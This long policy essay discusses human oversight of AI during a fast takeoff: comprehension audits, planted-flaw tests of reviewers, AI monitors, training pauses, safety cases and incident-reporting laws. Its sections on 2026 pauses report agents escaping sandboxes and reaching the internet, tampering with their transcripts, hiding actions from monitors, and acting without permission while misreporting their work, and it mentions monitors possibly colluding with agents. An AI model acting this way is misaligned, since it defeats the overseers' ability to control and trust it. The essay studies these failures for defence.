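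A related remedy is to change what the AI presents. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers behind the farm trial suggest that agents should give the best arguments for both sides or ask for the user's position first. The trial didn't test either idea, but there is some evidence for the first. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI systems argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. However, each question had a right answer in the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A committee assessing an unfamiliar danger may have neither advantage.

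### Separate briefings, dissent and reading time

Several reviewers give little protection if they all use the same AI. Suppose five people review a safety assessment, each helped by a copy of one model with the same preference on some debatable point, and each follows that preference 86 per cent of the time. All five will agree with the model 47 per cent of the time, and a majority will 98 per cent of the time. If the models' preferences were independent, all five reviewers would agree with one another only about 6 per cent of the time. IT之家 reports that the researchers behind the farm trial warn of such a "false consensus".

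Separate briefings can reduce this problem. A different developer's AI might brief one reviewer, while human staff brief another. Preparing several briefings takes more work, but it needn't add days if they are prepared at the same time. Models from different developers may still share tendencies, because they are trained on much of the same text.

A company would do better to find someone who actually doubts a proposal than to ask one committee member to argue against every proposal. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had an assigned critic with groups in which someone really disagreed. The real disagreement led the others to think of more and better solutions. A person who argues against everything soon becomes easy to ignore, and colleagues know that she may not believe what she says. The real doubter should have access to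 the data and an equal share of the meeting. If nobody doubts the proposal, an assigned critic is still better than none, particularly if she has to produce a rival plan that the committee could adopt.

Minimum reading times are the easiest remedy to enforce and probably the weakest. The 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues helped somewhat, but software can only measure how long a document stays open. Reading times also limit how much one person can approve. With a 30-minute minimum, a reviewer can approve at most 16 proposals in an eight-hour day. If more arrive, the company has to find more reviewers or refuse some proposals, and can't pretend that one person considered them all.

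### Comprehension audits

These remedies address how people decide, but people may follow all of them without understanding the proposal. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want companies to test understanding directly, with what they call comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks an important piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. The people responsible for it must then explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as students defend a thesis.

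Team members don't all have to understand everything, as long as at least one of them understands each important aspect. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and a good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. It doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

A team that fails an audit must stop that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes this kind of understanding a condition for continuing. They expect people to pay more attention if they know they may be audited, and cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier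 and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

The auditors examine only a sample, so the amount of work stays modest. If a company's staff don't understand one in ten of their projects, auditors who choose 20 projects at random have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that the staff don't understand. In practice, the auditors would choose the more important projects, which is sensible but makes the result harder to generalise to the others.

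The proposal is new, and nobody has shown that it works inside an AI company. In the farm trial, most of the analysts could give good reasons for their choices, but the reasons were often the agent's. An auditor who only asked for an explanation might have passed many of these analysts. It would be better to ask about things the AI never discussed, such as what result would have made the team choose the other method, or what would happen if one assumption were false.

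The minimum depth of understanding required is also a problem. It is realistic to accept that teams can't explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, but some of the most important safety decisions depend on knowing those causes. A team could pass an audit of its new training method by showing that it understood the code and the results, and still not know whether the trained model was deceptive.

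In a fast takeoff, audits would work best if done before the most urgent decisions. An auditor could test a team's understanding of a research method this month so that the company could use the method next month without another long review. Stopping work after a failed audit is safe for most research, but it could do harm if the team were patching hospital software. It might then be better for a second team that understood the work to take over the patching.

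### Planting flaws

A seeded-flaw test measures whether reviewers catch bad work. Somebody plants known faults in the material they review, and the organisation counts how many they find. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents. The American airport security agency projects images of fake weapons onto its screeners' live X-ray displays. American clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results the staff don't know, alongside real patients' samples, and face sanctions if they do badly.

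Pistillo and colleagues propose two such tests for AI companies. In one, testers plant flaws, such as a hidden back door in a code change, and the company reports how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. In the other, testers prepare flawed proposals for decisions that the company reserves for humans and count how many the decision-makers reject. Apollo Research has run tests like the first on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Anthropic said that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

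A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many flaws reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 15 of 20 planted flaws, or 75 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent, so they might be catching half of all such flaws or nearly all of them. The table shows how larger tests would improve the precision. Its last column assumes that one in ten real plans is flawed and that reviewers approve every sound one.

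| Planted flaws caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Share of approved plans that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 51–91% | 1.0–5.2% |
| 75 of 100 | 65–83% | 1.8–3.7% |
| 300 of 400 | 70–79% | 2.3–3.2% |

A test with 20 known flaws is enough to show that a review has become a formality. If reviewers catch only two, their true detection rate is very unlikely to be above a third. But the test is too small to track gradual decline. If reviewers caught 15 of 20 in spring and 10 of 20 in autumn, the difference could easily be chance.

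Testers also have to count how many sound plans the reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted flaw. If testers scored only the catch rate, reviewers would learn to object too often, and hospitals would wait longer for good patches.

### Why planted flaws can mislead

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task designed to resemble baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. If only one in a hundred real proposals contains a flaw, testing reviewers on a set in which half do will probably make them look better than they are.

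Realistic tests are therefore slow. If one in every hundred proposals has a planted flaw, reviewers have to read 2,000 proposals to see 20 flaws. A team that checks thousands of code changes a week can do this, but a committee that considers five major decisions a month can't. Even if one in five of its proposals had a planted flaw, the committee would need 20 months to see 20. It would have to practise on past or invented cases, preferably before a takeoff starts, and its members would know they were being tested. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate the committee's performance too.

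Planting flaws more often than they really occur may at least keep reviewers alert, so a company could plant them often for training and rarely for measurement. In both cases, someone has to remove every planted flaw before the work is used, including those that nobody caught, and the company has to keep a reliable list of them where its AI agents can't read it.

Human testers plant flaws that people can imagine, which reviewers are relatively likely to spot. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that AI makes errors that human judges tend to miss, a high score on these tests is weak evidence that reviewers would catch such errors. Testers can partly correct for this by reusing real errors that got past review and were discovered later. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track these errors in "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". The retrospectives come too late to prevent the original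 mistakes, but they are a good source of new test cases. Companies also need to renew the tests with each generation of AI, since the old flaws may no longer resemble the new model's errors.

### AI that helps the reviewers

People can't read most of what AI agents do, so they usually have to decide how to use AI to check it. If an attack appeared in one of 100,000 transcripts, a person reading 50 unflagged transcripts at random each week would have a 0.05 per cent chance of seeing it. AI monitors can at least look at every transcript.

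AI can also help people find faults they would have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and tested it partly on bugs that people had planted. Reviewers who used the model wrote more thorough criticisms than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the model did by itself. The task suited this kind of help because a programmer can check a specific complaint about a line of code in minutes.

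AI help is less reliable when the AI offers a verdict. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people's changes tended to make its answers worse.

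When AI reads scans more accurately than people, it is reasonable for people to step aside if someone monitors the results. But people check an AI's safety assessment partly because it may be wrong in a way that serves the AI's own aims. The AI in those experiments had no reason to mislead anyone, and average accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't measure how well people catch such errors. A company might accept slightly worse routine decisions in return for a better chance of noticing sabotage.

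Whether a monitor improves review also depends on how much people relax their own checking because of it. Taking the flight simulator figures as a rough guide, suppose people alone miss 3 per cent of serious problems, and people with a monitor catch everything it flags but miss 41 per cent of what it doesn't. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of the problems, 4.1 per cent still get past both, which is slightly worse than people alone. The monitor improves the result only if it catches more than about 93 per cent. Even a mediocre monitor is a great improvement when there is so much material that people alone would miss nearly all the problems, but it could do harm in the few decisions that people have time to study closely.

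The calculation assumes that the monitor misses problems by accident. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. In that case, a second copy of the monitor wouldn't help. A monitor from another developer might help. So might an older model that people understand better, though it may be unable to follow what the newer agent is doing.

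Reviewers can't rely on their own impressions to judge an AI adviser. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents bargained on people's behalf. Participants with Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices than those with Opus, but the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same (4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus). Of the 28 people who had used both, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

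A company can test how an AI assistant affects its reviewers by planting flaws in the work they check. It can give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and plant the same flaws for both halves, including some the assistant is known to miss. If the assisted reviewers catch more flaws overall but fewer of the ones the assistant misses, the company has learned where the assistant helps and where staff have started to trust it too much. It could then have the assistant search everything for problems, and have people judge the most serious decisions before they see the assistant's conclusions.

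## Pausing development to gain time

Separate briefings, planted flaws and comprehension audits can improve human review, but most also take time. If people can't decide faster, AI has to advance more slowly for them to keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason when his company slowed down in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

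If AI advances ten times faster than today, an 18-day response takes as long as six months of progress at the current pace. People could reduce that to 18 days of progress by deciding ten times faster, in under two days, or by slowing AI to its present pace. Slowing AI may be easier for a single company, since it can stop a training run within minutes but can't make its board review information ten times faster. However, its competitors may continue development while it pauses.

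### What a company can pause

A company can hold back a release, take away its agents' tools, stop using a model internally or stop training. The table shows roughly how much progress would still happen during a decision that takes 18 days if AI research had sped up tenfold.

| What the company pauses | What continues | Progress during the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Training and AI-run research | 6 months |
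| Tools, such as running code or reaching the internet | Research that AI can do without them | Between 18 days and 6 months |
| All use of AI in its research | Human research and training already under way | About 18 days, plus whatever the current run produces |
| Training | AI-run research on ideas for the next model | No new model, but up to 6 months of new ideas |

Holding back a release protects customers, but it gives the safety team almost no extra time if the most powerful models are already in use inside the company. Taking away an agent's tools is a quick way to contain an incident, because it can't break into anything without running code. Stopping the use of AI in research removes the cause of the acceleration. If a company stops only training, its AI researchers can go on designing the next model, and the jump in capabilities when training resumes may be larger than the one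 that led to the pause. A company that wants time to think should therefore stop both training and the use of AI in research.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a pause during a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the usual tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. If OpenAI had held back only the release, staff would have kept using a model that the company's tests couldn't assess.

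### The pauses of 2026

| Pause | Cause | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | For the largest run, more evidence of alignment and tested safeguards |
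| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | Public release | Permanent for this version | None; further training on the same base model |
| Anthropic, August | Claude models entered real systems during tests | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Not published in detail |

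Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August. Meanwhile, engineers isolated the programs that run model-written code and cut riskier work off from the internet. They moved safety research to the secured systems first, while many other Astra projects waited.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. The company estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Better oversight can therefore keep slowing development slightly after a pause ends.

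Despite the August repairs, an agent got online through a configuration error about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and the company paused again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet.

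Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections for logging, measurement and identity checks, and that the agents found flaws in almost every one. The company fixed the flaws it found and improved its shutdown systems. It found no easy way an agent could have reached the internet without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked until it judges its safeguards adequate.

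The second pause was shorter than the first but seems to have tested the defences harder, so a pause's length is a poor measure of what it achieves. The restart is also hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI announced it on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it has patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified this.

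In a separate case, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, which seems fair, since companies often drop products that test badly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists it among the company's efforts to pace development. The decision spared the public a worse model, but it gave people little extra time to prepare for the next one, because OpenAI can keep training from the same base.

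Anthropic announced on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios. By the end of the month it had reported stopping some evaluations and training environments, which was consistent with the announcement because it had not paused the models themselves. Both companies mostly stopped the activities that had just gone wrong. None of their published conditions for restarting included a number or required an outsider to agree.

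### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. This standing requirement could make some emergency pauses unnecessary. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a practice that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace to safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI calls meeting the standard of aviation or nuclear power an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

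OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence about the model's alignment, the tasks it trains on, how the company contains it and how well monitors can watch it. Staff should record their objections and imagine in advance how the run might fail. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the run, and the company should be able to pause it or return to an earlier version. Mowshowitz would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He wants the company to treat an attempted breach as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. He is right, since a blocked attempt shows as much about what the model will try as a successful one.

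Under most trigger conditions, training continues until someone finds a danger. Requiring a safety case stops training by default until someone shows that continuing is safe enough, so if reviewers run out of time, the model doesn't get stronger while they catch up.

The rule could also limit how fast a takeoff goes. If every stage of training needs a three-week review, a company can complete at most 17 stages a year, however quickly its AI researchers work. Ord's argument about generation times implies that a minimum time per stage would prevent growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. But a company could make each stage larger, so a safety case should also cap how much a model may improve before the next review.

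A safety case for training is unusually difficult because it must cover versions of the model that don't exist yet, whereas an aircraft stays the same while inspectors examine it. Approval should lapse at fixed points during the run, when reviewers can compare the model with the predictions in the case. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before it reached customers, but no outsider had to approve either step.

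### Amodei's three steps

If one company pauses, others can catch up, so several proposals would slow the whole industry. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay's general direction.

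Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do. Then the companies would coordinate the pace of development among themselves. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. For the second step, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic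 plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That could help, but companies can still race each other while meeting the same safety standard.

Companies might also slow down without a formal agreement. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. He didn't ask for an announcement, because competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Anthropic would lose little by waiting, and the delay would end automatically if nobody reciprocated. But it would apply only to releases, so both companies could still race to develop stronger models internally.

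Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. He used to prefer narrower technical rules but says AI companies blocked them for years.

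### One month and a convention

Another proposal is for the United States to promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once an intelligence explosion begins. During that month it would hold an international convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, the protection of democracy, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused in a way others could check, and refrained from aggression such as stealing models.

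A panel of experts would decide when the month begins, guided by AI test results, investment and economic data. It would have to begin before AI posed a serious risk of taking over and before any country became too powerful for others to pressure. But it should begin late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion was close, and for AI to help with the negotiations.

These conditions may conflict. By the time AI is good enough to help draft treaties, it may also be good enough to speed up its own development, and Ord's work suggests that the panel might not recognise an explosion in its first months. A panel that relies on measures of AI-run research would probably do better than one that waits for economic statistics, which arrive late. The panel could also declare an explosion that never comes, but pausing for a month unnecessarily would do far less harm than failing to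 pause when it was needed.

A month is very short for this agenda. The San Francisco conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had prepared a draft the year before. The convention would therefore have to choose between finished drafts and leave most details for later. It could extend the pause, or at least postpone irreversible steps such as claims to resources in space. If the delegates needed weeks to assemble, the pause would have to begin before they arrived, which would use up much of the month.

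### How long a lead lasts

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others objected to Amodei's essay, arguing that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, mainly China, and that slowing down more than that would create a serious national security risk.

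The length of a safe pause depends on how fast the follower moves as well as on the size of the lead. If the lead is measured in days of progress at today's pace, and each developer's pace as a multiple of today's, then

*days until the follower catches up = lead / (follower's pace − leader's pace)*

A lead of four months, or 122 days, gives these results.

| Leader | Follower | The lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
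| Stops | Today's pace | 122 days |
| Stops | 3 times | 41 days |
| Stops | 10 times | 12 days |
| Slows to 5 times | 10 times | 24 days |
| Slows to 9 times | 10 times | 122 days |

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have used up 9 per cent of a four-month lead over a follower advancing at today's pace, and 90 per cent if the follower were advancing ten times as fast. A country with the same lead could pause for a month and stay ahead only if its rival was advancing at less than about four times today's pace.

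The leader may be able to build a larger lead before pausing, which would allow a longer pause, but the danger grows the longer it waits. Suppose it automates its research and advances at ten times today's pace for a month, while the follower stays at today's pace. Its lead grows from 122 days to 392, so it could then pause for 39 days even if the follower also sped up tenfold. But during that month the leader's AI would have made ten months of progress, perhaps passing the point where the pause was needed.

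The formula assumes that followers do all their own research. If a rival steals the leader's model, the lead disappears at once, so a pause requires good security. Followers that depend partly on copying the leader's published methods and models may slow down when the leader pauses, in which case the lead would last longer.

There may also be no single leader. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi warned in October that stronger competition from Google and Meta might complicate a slowdown. When several companies are level, none can pause alone for more than a few days without falling behind. They need to pause together, and each has to know whether the others have really stopped.

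### Checking a pause without watching everyone

CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. One reason is that satellites can photograph missile silos, but from outside, a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because much of the computing consists of running the model on practice tasks, which resembles running it for customers. Inspectors would therefore need to see what the chips were doing.

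Companies could make a pause easier to confirm by sharing their training plans. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that before a large run, companies tell the public or trusted partners when they expect it to begin and end, how much computing power they expect it to use, and whether the model may approach a risk threshold. An evaluator inside the company could then compare the schedule with the company's computing records. The evaluators at OpenAI are well placed to do this, but their first assignments concern alignment and safeguards. Their contracts would need to cover computing records before anyone relied on these evaluators to confirm a pause.

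On the panel with Hendrycks, Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much surveillance a ban would require depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today, and software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The same run would need about 86,000 chips after a month, 16,000 after a year and 400 after three years. Inspectors can watch the few sites with 100,000 chips, but they would have to search many ordinary offices and universities to find every group of 400.

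A pause of a few months therefore needs little surveillance, but an indefinite one needs more every year unless it also slows research on efficiency. This objection applies to Hendrycks's proposal but hardly to the one-month convention. Supporters of a long pause might reply that states already control some dangerous materials, such as uranium, without watching everyone. But uranium doesn't become more potent over time, whereas efficiency research can make the same amount of computing power 250 times more effective in three years.

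### Protective work during a pause

A badly designed pause could also stop work that makes people safer. Flaws in hospital software, for example, would go unfixed while attackers continued to use models already available. Hendrycks would let companies keep selling access to existing models while using the time to make those models more secure and patch critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's September pause supports his view. The agents testing the company's defences also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. If OpenAI had switched off every advanced model, it would not have found the flaw that way.

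Exceptions to a pause create a loophole, because a developer can describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. The exceptions could be the classes of use that reviewers clear in advance, as long as nobody uses the results to train a more capable model during the pause.

A pause can also make protective decisions easier, because part of the harm from delay comes from attackers getting better AI. If all leading developers slowed down and the daily harm in the hospital example fell from 2 units to 0.2, reviewers would have 16 days to check the patch instead of none. A pause by one company would help much less, since attackers could use another company's models.

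### What must be ready on the first day

A pause can be over before people have organised themselves to use it. OpenAI needed ten days after the alarm of 19 July to shut down every version of the models involved. In a pause that could last only 12 days, that would leave two for deciding anything. Before a pause begins, a company therefore needs:

- a current list of the models, copies and training runs that have to stop
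- a list of protective uses that may continue, with secured computers to run them on
- the questions that people want to answer, and working tests for them
- outside evaluators who already have access and know the systems
- a written restart condition, and the names of the people who must agree that the company has met it

The condition for restarting development is the part of a pause plan most likely to cause a dispute. A condition such as "confidence in our safeguards" lets the developer decide alone, under pressure from competitors and investors. A better condition would be, for example, that an outside team has tried for five days to break out of the training environment and failed, and has confirmed that every flaw found earlier is fixed.

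The company also has to decide what happens if the pause ends without agreement on whether to resume. If training restarts automatically, developers who want to continue only have to wait, but if it stays stopped, a single cautious reviewer could use up the company's whole lead. A partial restart is a reasonable default. As OpenAI did in August, the company could run small models in the secured systems while the largest run stays on hold, to gather evidence about the new safeguards before depending on them.

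## What governments can decide within days, and how exercises test it

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, but a government can make every developer in its territory pause at the same time. It can do so within days only if companies report dangers quickly and the law already allows it to act.

### How soon companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would add federal deadlines.

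| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace | Regular reports on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 5 months; 10 days | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 month | Largely follows California |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3 weeks to 5 months | None specifically on internal use |
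| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 month; 10 days | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | 5 months | None |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, a condition the FRONTIER Act doesn't have. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 might have depended on a clause about models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Chan and colleagues note that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which might qualify as such deception.

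The deadlines also start at different times. California's starts when a company discovers an incident. The FRONTIER Act's starts when the company "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has happened, which makes it harder for a company to delay its report by not concluding that there was an incident. OpenAI's staff knew by the end of June that agents were using an internal service as a message board. If that had been enough to start the reporting period on 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack. But OpenAI could have argued that a message board wasn't a loss of control, which the bill doesn't define.

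The FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to review every report from a developer, but it sets no deadline for the review.

### Reports on internal use

A takeoff would begin inside AI companies, where these rules are weakest. A summary every three months would be far too infrequent in a fast takeoff. The EU's AI Act mainly concerns models placed on the European market. One of its recitals excludes purely internal use that doesn't affect people's rights and isn't essential to providing a product or service to others. A model that only did research for its developer might therefore fall outside the Act.

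Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify which figures companies must report. They suggest requiring companies to report the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Companies could also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would help economists estimate the return to research effort. Governments would need to know how a company decides to give AI a larger role in research, and who oversees the AI when it makes important research decisions.

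Written reports would still come from the company. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider having independent evaluators test a system before internal use begins, or placing them permanently inside some companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its inspectors at power plants. An inspector on site could have asked about the message board in May without waiting for anyone at OpenAI to decide it was an incident.

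### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already taken a leading AI model out of use within a day, though indirectly. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Late that day, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company had concluded it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

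The government therefore used export controls, but its order formally applied only to foreigners, and Anthropic complied by shutting off access worldwide. The department ended the restriction 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that it had been notified of the decision and would begin restoring access the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* confirms that customers got Fable 5 back from 1 July.

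The government's reasons are harder to establish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials had not published the order, which, according to Anthropic, cited "national security authorities". Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified the order or what Anthropic had to do to get it lifted.

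In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and says companies now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. If companies do check, a second such order would have much less effect, because Americans could keep using the model.

Such an order would be a poor way to stop a takeoff. A company that lost its foreign researchers would slow down, but its American staff could keep training the model and using it for research. Eighteen days is also a long time to leave a mistaken order in place. Anyone who had been using the two models to find software flaws also lost access to them.

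Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted by EIN Presswire. The European Commission has had a more direct power since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this too concerns models on the market.

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber capabilities of advanced models. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the order asks companies to take part in voluntary tests and to give access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release. That gives officials some warning of a new product, but a company could use a model internally for months before the 30 days began.

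### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require the most powerful models to have an off switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to use it (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

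The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies must be able to stop running the system, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down.

The department would have to consider requiring graduated steps. A company might first slow the system down or reduce its computing power, then disable a dangerous capability, and only then suspend the system or shut it down. The company could also move services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, so that a hospital, for instance, didn't lose its software overnight.

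Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

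A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident has occurred. Evidence of a credible risk isn't enough, though it can trigger the graduated steps if the department's rules require them. This limit is a serious weakness in a fast takeoff, when officials may have good evidence of a danger before it does any harm.

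The bill handles appeals better because it specifies what happens if nobody decides. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force during the appeal. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. A company that breaks the emergency rules risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Defying an order for 18 days could cost $360 million, which is most of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered but might not deter the largest.

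### Whether the Hugging Face attack would count

The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. That may be why the bill fits the case badly. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills.

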